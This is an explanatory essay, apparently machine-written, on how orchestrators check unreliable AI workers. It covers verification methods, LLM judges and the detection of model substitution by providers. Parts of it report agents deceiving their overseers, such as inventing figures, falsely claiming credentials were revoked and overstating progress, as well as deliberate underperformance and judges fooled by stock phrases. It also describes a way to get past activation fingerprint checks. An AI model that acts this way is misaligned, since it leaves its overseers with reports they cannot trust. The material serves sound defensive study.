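# How an orchestrator can get reliable results from unreliable or unverified AI workers

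## The orchestrator, its workers and the four ways a worker can fail

An orchestrator is a system that divides a job into subtasks, assigns them to other systems, called workers, and decides which of the results to accept. A worker receives and returns each subtask as a unit. It may be a language model that answers a single prompt, an agent (a language model that calls tools in a loop until it stops), or a remote machine running an ordinary program. Some orchestrators are short programs with a fixed list of subtasks, and others are language models that draw up the list as they go. Older papers on distributed computing call the orchestrator a "master" or "supervisor".

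An orchestrator divides the job, assigns the subtasks, collects the results, accepts or rejects each one, and assembles the accepted results into an answer. Deciding which results to accept is the hard step. An orchestrator delegates because doing everything itself would take too long or cost too much, so it cannot check the results by redoing all the work.

*Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann, 2025) describes a job as a task graph, where an arrow runs from one subtask to another if the second needs information from the first. The arrows never form a loop, because none of the subtasks in a loop could start. The job takes at least as long as its longest chain of subtasks, however many workers are free.

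The example used throughout is a company that has 200 contracts and needs the amount due under each, and then the total. The task graph has 200 reading subtasks with no arrows between them, and an arrow from each to a final addition, which the orchestrator does itself. Each contract has one correct amount, and every worker has a reliability of 95%, meaning that it reads the amount correctly 95% of the time.

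If a worker has a 95% chance of reading each contract correctly, its errors are independent (a mistake on one contract doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next), and the orchestrator accepts every answer, then the chance that all 200 amounts are right is 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035, or about one in 28,500. On average, ten amounts will be wrong, and the orchestrator can't tell which ones. An even chance of getting all 200 right requires a reliability of about 99.65% per contract. A 95% chance requires 99.974%, or one error in roughly 3,900 readings.

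### From volunteered computers to sub-agents

The setting is much older than language models. The best-known early case is SETI@home, a search for radio signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, describe how the project sent telescope recordings from 1998 to 2020 to more than 100,000 home computers volunteered by their owners. A program cut the recordings into 256 narrow frequency bands and into stretches of 107 seconds. Dividing a job can itself introduce errors, so neighbouring stretches overlapped by about 20 seconds. A fixed point in the sky takes around 13 seconds to drift through the telescope's view, and without the overlap a cut could have split a signal between two volunteers, leaving neither machine with enough of it to detect.

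BOINC, a general platform for projects of this kind, came out of the same Berkeley laboratory; work on it began in 2002 and its first project started in 2004. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counts about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices. Scientists put up with such workers, he explains, because they are cheap. A project with a throughput of one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second) cost about $100,000 a year to run, against $42 million for the same computing power from Amazon. But the scientists had no assurance about the machines, which are anonymous, come and go, and reply at unpredictable times. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), BOINC's basic design principle is that everything except the central servers is unreliable and possibly malicious, so it usually accepts a result only when separate machines agree.

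Crowdsourcing then used people as the workers. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) treats volunteer computing and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments, as the same problem.

With language models, both the orchestrator and its workers can be AI. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts three to five sub-agents in parallel and writes up what they return. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this pattern as the starting point for most uses. In code review, a typical case, one sub-agent looks for security holes, another checks test coverage, and the orchestrator merges their reports. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, describes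 agents that split a task and work in parallel while a verifier checks their work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, though an OpenAI researcher conceded that 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the advantages and problems of distributed computing also appear in teams of language models. The distributed computing literature is therefore a reasonable place to look for remedies, but the analogy has limits.

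BOINC's projects had to recruit every machine, but an orchestrator can start another copy of a model with a single call. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will", where forking means duplicating it partway through a task. Second opinions are therefore easier to get than by recruiting strangers, but they still cost money. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, as ordinary chats. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a copy's opinion is less informative than a stranger's. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of code.

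The kinds of results that workers return have changed too. Christoforou and colleagues assume that every task has a unique solution, which is reasonable for arithmetic and for most questions with a fixed list of answers. A research summary has no unique solution. Two good summaries may differ in every sentence, so disagreement between workers no longer proves that one of them is wrong. The contract example was chosen to avoid this difficulty, and methods that work for contracts should be rechecked before they are applied to essays.

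### Four kinds of failure

A worker may send no reply, or send it too late to use. Augustine and colleagues report that in Hadoop, a system for processing data across many machines, the master records a worker as dead after a set interval without contact and gives its work to another. In 2025, by contrast, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system waited for every sub-agent in a batch, so one slow search could hold up everything. In the contract job, the orchestrator cannot compute the total if even one of the 200 replies is missing.

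A random error is a wrong result that another attempt would probably correct. For example, a worker reads 84,000 as 48,000, then reads it correctly the second time.

A systematic error happens every time. Suppose some contracts state the amount both before and after tax, and the company needs the after-tax figure, but the worker always takes the pre-tax one.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure random and systematic error separately. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two terms, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. Variance made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and resampling often fixed failures caused by variance. The study tested models from 2025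 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family), so the proportions may well have shifted since.

A single reliability figure doesn't show whether a worker's errors are random or repeated. Suppose two workers are each right on 95% of the 200 contracts. The first has an independent 5% chance of error each time it reads a contract. The second always misreads the same ten contracts, the ones with two tax figures, and gets the rest right. Rereading a contract will probably correct the first worker's error but not the second's. The first worker's chance of getting all 200 right in a single pass is 0.000035, and the second's is zero.

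However, a perfectly consistent model will also vary its answers if the question has several reasonable readings or if the model has no preference between the options, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes and asked each one 20 times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The paper also disputes Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models are often less coherent, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. That dispute is unsettled, but ambiguity still matters when an orchestrator delegates work. If workers disagree about the "amount due" in a contract with two candidate figures, clarifying the instruction will help more than asking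 for a tenth reading. Anthropic's orchestrator caused this kind of confusion by telling sub-agents to "research the semiconductor shortage". One investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

The remaining kind is strategic error, where the result depends on what the worker gains by reporting it. BOINC projects reward volunteers with credit, a public score for work done. Anderson notes that when a computation nearly always gives the same answer, as in testing large numbers for primality, a volunteer can cheat by returning that answer every time without computing anything, and will usually get the credit.

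Language-model agents produce something similar without a scoreboard. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) shows runs in which the agent's log contains a line such as "Extracted value: None", and the agent then reports a definite figure, or creates a file and cites it as the source. The paper attributes this to a general incentive to finish the task. The ten runs it describes in detail were hand-picked as illustrations, so they show that this happens but not how often. They also don't show whether the behaviour responds to incentives or is just a habit of never leaving a field blank.

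*DecepEval* (2026) gets closer to an answer because it compares runs under pressure to succeed with neutral ones. Deception was more frequent under pressure in all three kinds of task. In a cybersecurity case, the agent failed to reach the system it was supposed to work on and correctly noted that it did not know whether the stolen or outdated credentials still worked, but it reported that they had been revoked. In a programming task, the agent under pressure overstated how much it had finished, while the agent in the neutral run truthfully reported that it had not delivered the implementation. It is fair to call deception "strategic" when the report changes with the incentive even though the facts stay the same.

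In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) judge that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed on purpose. They expect this to change once agents act for different users and companies, each with its own aims. Christoforou and colleagues include a malicious type of worker that always returns a wrong result. This simplifies the mathematics, but a real saboteur would presumably give correct results most of the time so that it kept receiving work.

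### Why the result alone does not identify the failure

Suppose a worker replies 48,000 for contract 63 and the true amount is 84,000. The worker may have swapped two digits, it may always mistake the first instalment for the whole sum, or it may have failed to open the file and made up a plausible number. The orchestrator can't tell which from the reply alone, and a correct reading of some other contract might also give 48,000. A missing reply is no clearer, since a crashed worker and a slow one look identical until the slow one answers.

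Many systems withhold information that would help the orchestrator work out why a worker failed. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal AI agents in which the orchestrator receives only the sub-agent's result, without the reasoning behind it. This usefully keeps the orchestrator's context (the text it can work with at one time) small, however complicated the subtask was. But when users told Anthropic that its research agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor sources or broken tools until they recorded every step of each run.

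To tell the failures apart, an orchestrator needs something besides the result: a second attempt, a log, a comparison under different incentives, or other reports about the same facts. Anthropic tested how well models use the last of these. A listening agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the true reports. As the rate of lying rose, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. In the plain version of the contract job, even the best listener could not catch false reports this way, because each contract goes to one worker and no two reports overlap.

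### Correctness, cost and duration

Every remedy takes money or time, so the orchestrator's objective has to include both. Suppose P is the probability that the whole job is correct, C is its cost and T is its duration. The orchestrator can minimise C while meeting fixed targets, such as a P of at least 0.99 and a T of at most an hour. Or it can put a price on correctness and delay and maximise V × P − C − k × T, where V is the value of a fully correct job and k is the cost of each hour's delay. If a correct total is worth $10,000 to the company, the expected value of 200 unchecked readings, V × P, is 35 cents.

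That figure depends on counting a job with one error as worthless, which is right for the total but too harsh for other uses. If each amount triggers a separate payment, the 190 correct payments are still useful, and each of the ten errors affects only one payment. It then also matters whether the company can get the money back. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should decide how strictly to supervise it.

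Paying more for a worker does not necessarily make its work more correct. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports on groups of agents at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that rebuilt the SQLite database from its documentation. Some runs used one model for everything, and others used an expensive model to plan and a cheap one to carry out the plan. Quality was similar across the runs, but costs varied enormously. This evidence comes from a single project and is the company's own measurement.

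The trade-off between time and cost is more predictable. Understanding AI cites tests from Anthropic in which 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30 over two hours, though the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. It also cites Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, who uses a parameter from economics, λ, to describe how well a task divides among workers. At λ = 1, extra workers never slow each other down. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. In the usual form of the model, where speed grows as the number of workers to the power λ, 100 agents would finish 10 to 25 times sooner than one agent and cost 4 to 10 times as much in total. For reading contracts, λ is close to 1 because each contract can be read independently.

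### Reliability, correctness and aims

People who talk about "trusting" a worker tend to conflate three unknowns: how reliable it is, whether a particular result is correct, and what its aims are. Reliability is how often the worker is right over the long run, and its past results are evidence of this. But even if a worker is 95% reliable, its record can't establish whether it read contract 63 correctly. Checking the contract can, though that reveals little about the other 199. Tomašev and colleagues discuss matching trust to a worker's true capabilities separately from the principal-agent problem, the economists' name for delegation to someone with different motives. The worker's aims are part of the principal-agent problem. A good record is weak evidence about them, because a worker may do honest work only while it benefits from doing so.

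The primality cheat shows how much these can differ. If 99 of every 100 numbers on the list are composite, a machine that always answers "composite" is 99% reliable, which is higher than any of the contract readers. Yet it computes nothing and misses every prime the project was looking for.

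## Checking a result before accepting it

The primality cheat stops working if the machine has to give a factor whenever it answers "composite". One division shows whether the factor is genuine, however long the machine took to find it. Many tasks are similarly slow to do but quick to check, so an orchestrator that delegates them can check every result while doing only a small part of the work itself.

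### Tasks that are cheap to check

Matrix multiplication is the standard example of a result that takes less work to check than to compute. Suppose a worker receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. Computing the product by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C with about 3n². The orchestrator picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match.

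Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the orchestrator rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the orchestrator misses the error because the column of C that contains it is multiplied by zero. Two of the four possible choices of r with entries 0 or 1 catch this error.

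A wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2. To see why, take any wrong entry of C and hold every entry of r fixed except the one that multiplies it. Switching that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the row, so the mismatch can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the work. The orchestrator must choose r after the worker returns C, because a worker that knew r could put its errors where r has zeros.

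Augustine and colleagues build efficient checks like this for matrix products and sorting when some workers are malicious. The workers check each other's outputs against short digests held by the supervisor, which increases the total work by only a constant factor.

A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with its answer. A separate checker, usually much faster than the original algorithm, uses the witness to confirm the answer. Suppose a worker reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The orchestrator checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can exceed 6. Researchers have found witnesses for particular problems, but there is no general method for producing them, and a witness can take more computing to produce than the answer.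 For example, proving a large number composite takes far less computing than finding a factor, so a project that required a factor as the witness would prevent false claims but lose most of its progress.

In the contract job, a natural witness is the sentence that states the amount. A program can confirm in milliseconds that the sentence is in the file and contains the number. This check catches a worker that never opened the file, but not one that quoted the pre-tax figure.

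The usual check for code is a unit test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It doesn't check how the program handles other inputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the tests in two sets of coding exercises and ran them on larger, hidden sets of tests. Some failed, and programs written by weaker models failed more often. *KernelAudit* (2026) found a wider gap between passing and being correct for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. Each validator accepted between 43% and 81% of 338 faulty kernels and wrongly rejected between 9 and 21 of 163 good ones. These figures depend on the study's definition of a correct kernel, which may differ from the rules the kernels' developers were following.

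Proof checkers are stricter. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false acceptances. However, the formal statement may not be what the mathematician meant. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning unnoticed. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also provable, because there is no case in which it could fail.

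Checking can be very accurate in mathematics even without a full formal proof, if the worker has to produce something concrete. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models looked for counterexamples to false statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement. One of the paper's authors then judged 177 proposed counterexamples by hand. Two of the 101 that the programs had accepted were wrong, and two of the 76 they had rejected were right.

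All of these methods check whether a result meets a specification, but not whether the specification is correct. Freivalds' test confirms that C is the product of A and B, but A and B may be the wrong matrices. If the company's instructions don't mention tax, a checker that follows the same instructions will accept the pre-tax figure from every worker that returns it. The easiest defence is probably for a person to work through a few contracts, including some awkward ones, before the orchestrator sends out the rest. These checks also don't show which model produced the result; that requires a different kind of proof.

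### What an acceptance is worth

Most checkers make mistakes in both directions. Let p be the probability that a result is right before the check, R the probability that the checker accepts a right result, and W the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A fraction p × R of all results are then right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p) × W are wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted result is right:

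odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × R / W

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses it to build a general theory of checking and voting. If R equals W, the check doesn't change the odds, however strict the checker seems.

Suppose the company's checker accepts 95% of right readings and 20% of wrong ones. Before the check, the odds that a reading is right are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which gives 90.25 to 1, so an accepted reading is 98.9% likely to be right. If the orchestrator sends every rejected contract out for a fresh reading until it has 200 accepted amounts, the chance that all 200 are right is about 0.11, compared with 0.000035 without the check. If a correct total is worth $10,000, the expected value rises from 35 cents to about $1,100, before costs.

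Repeating the rejected readings adds little work. On the first pass, the workers get 190 contracts right and ten wrong on average. The checker accepts 180.5 of the right readings and two of the wrong ones. It rejects the other 17.5, of which 9.5 were right, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. A mistaken rejection only means that a worker reads the contract again, and the whole job takes about 219 readings instead of 200.

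Papers use "false-accept rate" to mean either the share of wrong results that a checker accepts or the share of accepted results that are wrong. This checker's rate is 20% in the first sense and 1.1% in the second. *KernelAudit* uses the second sense and reports rates of 52% to 67%, which are high partly because so many of the kernels were faulty before checking.

A second checker with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 429 to 1. The chance that all 200 amounts are right then rises to about 0.63. This holds only if the checkers err independently, meaning the second is no more likely to accept a wrong reading that the first accepted than one it rejected. If the second checker always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 0.11. Suppose instead that both checkers always accept the same tenth of wrong readings, and each independently accepts a ninth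 of the rest. Each still accepts 20% of wrong readings overall, but the chance that all 200 amounts are right is only 0.27.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why each added check helps less. The errors that survive one check tend to be the ones that fool the checker, so later checks face errors that are harder to catch. In Han's synthetic example, half of the answers start out right and each check accepts 30% of wrong ones. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct. If verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%. More checks can even do harm. If some right answers look odd and rarely pass, while some wrong ones nearly always pass, a long series of checks removes the right answers faster. Checkers share errors with each other and with workers for much the same reasons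 that workers share errors.

Each extra check also adds more calls than the one before, because a candidate has to pass all of them. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) simulates a worker that is right 55% of the time and independent checkers with R/W = 6. The first check raises the average number of calls per accepted answer from 1 to 3.8, and the fourth raises it from 11.7 to 17.3.

The odds rule also shows that false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Halving the false acceptances in the contract job, from 20% to 10%, doubles the odds, while eliminating the false rejections improves them by only 5%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems in which agents build on each other's lemmas. A weak checker lets false lemmas accumulate until they ruin the run, so the aim is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting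 no more than a small share of valid ones.

Without that limit, a checker could score perfectly by rejecting everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) found such checkers when it had language models write checking programs for agents' tasks. In the tests with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs in each condition rejected every result, right or wrong, and these programs produced over 93% of all false rejections. This fault is easy to find by running the checker on one result known to be right.

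### Retrying until the checker accepts

The 98.9% figure applies only if every contract is equally easy. Suppose the worker reads one difficult contract correctly only 10% of the time. The odds that a reading is right are 1 to 9 before the check. Multiplying by 4.75 gives 0.53 to 1, so an amount that the checker accepts is only about 35% likely to be right. The checker accepts an amount after 3.6 attempts on average.

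Further attempts don't make an accepted result more likely to be correct, because each has the same chances as the last. They only make the checker more likely to accept something. The worst case is the worker that always misreads the same ten contracts. If the checker judges each attempt afresh, with a 20% chance of accepting the wrong amount, it will eventually accept all ten wrong amounts, after five attempts each on average.

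A worker's average reliability can hide errors concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the worker always reads 180 of the 200 contracts correctly and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its average is still 95%, but after checking and retrying, the chance that all 200 amounts are right is 0.02, compared with 0.11 if it were 95% reliable on every contract.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by having real models write 200 programs each per exercise. They counted a benefit for each correct program accepted and a penalty for each wrong one. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the exercises that needed many attempts were the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for wrong programs was high enough, the best number of attempts for a weak model was zero. Some weak models' accepted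 programs were correct less often than a stronger model's first attempts, so no amount of retrying could close the gap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on which models are used.

A limit on attempts works because repeated rejections suggest that a contract is unusually hard for the worker. With the company's checker, an ordinary contract has a 0.07% chance of three rejections in a row, compared with 38% for the contract that the worker reads correctly 10% of the time. A contract that has failed three times is therefore worth escalating to a stronger worker or a person.

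An orchestrator that retries until a result passes stops at the first one the checker accepts, which may be right or may only look right to the checker. The risk of accepting a wrong result grows if the orchestrator generates a hundred candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, or if it sends the checker's objections back to the worker. The objections may help the worker find its mistake, but they also show it what to leave out next time. Aksu warns that under this kind of pressure a fixed checker accepts more and more wrong results, until its approval is no longer evidence that a result is right, and recommends checks that run or recompute something over judgements of plausibility.

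### Language models as checkers

When nothing can be run or recomputed, the checker is usually another language model. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested this in teams of three agents. A planner read the requirements, an executor did the work, and a verifier with access to the requirements and the executor's evidence decided whether to approve it. The operating system enforced these roles, and a fixed grading script determined whether the work was correct. Verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the script's checks and rejected less than 19% of the work that passed. The share of failing work approved was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Haiku often approved work without looking at the evidence, and Gemini often repeated the executor's claim to have finished.

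Many verifiers gave no verdict. If the orchestrator treats a missing verdict as a rejection, as Aksu recommends, the share of failing work that gets through falls to 22.3%. In another experiment, removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points. Every role in that team used Gemini-3 Flash, the worst of the three models at checking, so the result is weak evidence against verifiers in general.

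*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table shows what would happen with the 200 contracts if the same rates applied and the orchestrator retried every rejected reading.

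| Checker | Accepts if right | Accepts if wrong | Odds multiplied by | Chance all 200 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's checker | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0.11 |
| Language model on MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 0.015 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (*Checking the Checkers*) | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30.4 | 0.71 |
| Verifier agents (Kim and colleagues) | over 81% | 49.4% | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.002 to 0.006 |

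The strict checker is by far the most useful here, although the job would take about 346 readings. But researchers tested it on wrong answers they had made by corrupting right ones, and Han argues that only the worker's own errors give a fair measurement. Some judges are also easy to fool deliberately. According to the review, single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

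A checker's error rates also depend on whose work it is checking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to questions from 12 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right solution from Qwen3-32B, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution was right by only 1.2. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, but a strong model that makes an early mistake often reasons consistently from it.

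Difficulty also matters, because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, they reject right answers because their own are wrong. A stronger checker therefore helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, or with strong workers, GPT-4o checked little better than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A cheap worker can still do well with a strong checker. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, checking by GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

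These models are old, but newer ones seem to have the same difficulty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) asked models to recognise wrong answers that had passed an automatic check. They did this well when the answers came from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. On wrong answers of the kind they produce themselves, two models from leading laboratories scored only 0.59 to 0.64, modestly above chance. GPT-5.6 scored somewhat higher, but still far below the scores for the small model's answers. The paper presents this comparison as motivation for further work, not as a tested result. A checker from a different model family may help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions resembling their own reasoning, and that checkers from another family often improved results more than self-checking did.

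### Checking intermediate steps

If the work has many dependent steps, a check on the final result catches errors late. Suppose a job has 20 steps in a row, each with a 5% chance of error, and a check takes as much work as a step and is always right. If the orchestrator checks only at the end and starts again after a failure, the job takes as much work as 59 steps on average. Checking every step reduces this to 42, and checking every fourth step, then redoing only the last four when a check fails, reduces it to 31. The best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/p), where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and p is the error rate per step.

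*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the best interval between checks and tests its predictions on GPT-6 Astra. The predicted interval was the cheapest at every price of checking tested. A program checked each stretch of work, so the result doesn't show how well the formula would work if a fallible model did the checking.

In *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) use language models to check much shorter stretches of text. Their system, SeqCV, runs subtasks in sequence and gives each one the verified results of those before it. It accepts each short piece of text an agent writes only if several different models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the piece and divides the subtask further. A mistake that all the models share would still pass. Yao and colleagues report accuracy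 that is, in the best case, 30% higher than that of existing agent systems. They also report higher effective throughput than parallel pipelines, because SeqCV avoids correcting the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compare the two approaches more directly. They line up several agents' solutions, find the steps where the solutions diverge, and ask a model which branch has the better evidence. Across four agent systems, this method was about three percentage points more accurate than taking the most common answer. A model that judged whole solutions did slightly worse than the most common answer in three of the four systems. They tested only small open models, and they also trained their judge not to side with the majority, so the gain may not come entirely from looking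 at single steps.

The 200 contract readings don't depend on each other, so running them in sequence would take longer and gain little. Intermediate checks would be more useful within a single contract, such as after the worker has found the payment clause and before it works out the tax.

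## Proving that a worker ran the model and the job it was given

The contract readers' 95% reliability applies to one particular model. If the company rents that model from a provider, the provider can save money by running a cheaper one, and the reply "84,000" looks the same whichever model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies this problem, called model substitution, in which a provider advertises one model and serves another, such as a version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of 70 billion. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways a provider can save money: quantizing the model (storing each parameter in fewer bits), skipping some of its layers, cutting off the start of a long document, or returning a stored answer to an earlier, similar request.

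Suppose the provider sends one contract in ten to a model that is right only 80% of the time. On average, 13 amounts will be wrong instead of ten. Even if the company later counted the errors, it would learn little, because the genuine model's count varies by about three from job to job.

A provider can also run the wrong computation by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

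### Detecting substitution from the text

A single answer rarely reveals that a worker used a substitute model, so text-based tests pool many answers. Suppose a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, and each of its answers reveals the substitution with probability q. After m requests, the chance of having missed it is about e^(−εqm). *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates that an auditor needs ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests to keep that chance below δ. If 10% of requests go to the substitute and half of its answers reveal it, 60 requests give a 95% chance of catching it. If only 1% go to the substitute, it takes 600. Real audits need more, because answers from the genuine model sometimes look suspicious too. In the paper's control, two genuine copies of the same model triggered the test on up to 3% of queries.

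Honest providers also choose different settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each token) or a hidden opening instruction. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. An honest change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers together, while a substituted model produces individual answers that stand out. The method detects 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, whereas other tests that tolerate the same honest settings had no power to detect it with 200 requests.

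*KBF* (2026) has the best detection rate. It uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one often answers differently. Across 16 commercial services, it flagged all 155 substitutions that would have saved money and none of the 16 honest controls. But it compares a suspect reseller with the official service, so it can't detect a swap made by the official provider.

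Quantization is harder to detect from the text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detection depended on the questions and the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that most outside auditors see only a finished product and can't control its prompts or settings. An orchestrator writes its own prompts, which helps, but a provider that recognised the test questions could send only those to the genuine model. Even a perfect test of this kind couldn't show which model read contract 63.

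### Recomputing a sample

An orchestrator can ask a worker for the model's activations as well as its text. A language model computes thousands of these internal values for every token it writes, and those in its last layer determine the probabilities of the next token. A different model will produce different activations even if it writes the same words.

Prime Intellect, a company that pools other people's computers, developed TOPLOC, which uses the model's activations as a fingerprint. As the worker writes an answer, it records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, packs their positions and sizes into a short code, and sends the code with the answer. This commits the worker to those values before it knows which answers will be checked. A verifier with its own copy of the model then picks some answers at random, runs each question and its finished answer through the model, and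 compares the activations with the code. Checking an answer is faster than writing it because the model can process all the tokens at once.

If a worker cheats on 20 of the 200 contracts, the verifier has an 89% chance of catching at least one by recomputing 20 at random. If the worker cheats on only one contract, the chance is 10%.

Two machines that correctly run the same model on the same input don't get exactly the same activations, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. When rounding to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order varies with the type of graphics processor (GPU), the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token,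 and produced 80 different texts.

TOPLOC accepts any activations within a fixed tolerance. Researchers disagree about how well this detects quantization. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a developer of TOPLOC, states that the method reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold fails to detect changes as small as those from quantization.

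They also point out a gap in every method of this kind. A worker could write the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the genuine model once, and send the resulting activations. The fingerprint would match because it shows only that the genuine model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

Token-DiFR checks a worker's output by fixing the randomness used to choose each token. Many services choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the worker and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and in tests they chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier measures how far its total for the worker's token falls below its highest total. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "84" and 5.2 for "48", and the worker wrote "48". Rounding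 could explain that gap of 0.1, but it could hardly explain a gap of 3.

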